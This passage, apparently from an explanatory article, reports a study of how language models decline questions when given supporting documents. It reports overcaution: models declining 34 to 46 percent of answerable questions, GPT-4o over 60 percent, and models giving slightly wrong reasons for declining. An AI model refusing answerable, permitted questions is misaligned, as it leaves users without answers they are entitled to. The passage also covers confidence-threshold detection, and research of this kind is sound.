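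The models also declined too often. They declined 34% of the answerable questions when given one document and 46% when given several. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions in the single-document set, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones.

The paper's headline measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model also gives the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document (73.0%), and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several (47.4%). These figures understate how often the models decline. When a passage had the wrong level of detail, for instance, the models usually declined but said that information was missing. That explanation is slightly wrong, but the user still doesn't get a fabricated answer.

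Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason longer raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had a larger effect. At every size tested, versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained on pairs of better and worse responses had higher refusal accuracy than versions with only ordinary fine-tuning. Some newer models may do better, since Claude Fable 5.1 almost never invented an answer in Signal65's tests with supplied documents.

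A confidence threshold is a weak backup here. Agnimo and colleagues also tested their scores on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based responses in which people marked unsupported passages. Sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.64, and semantic entropy had 0.42, which is worse than chance. A company that adds search to its assistant therefore can't assume a threshold chosen for answers from memory will still work.
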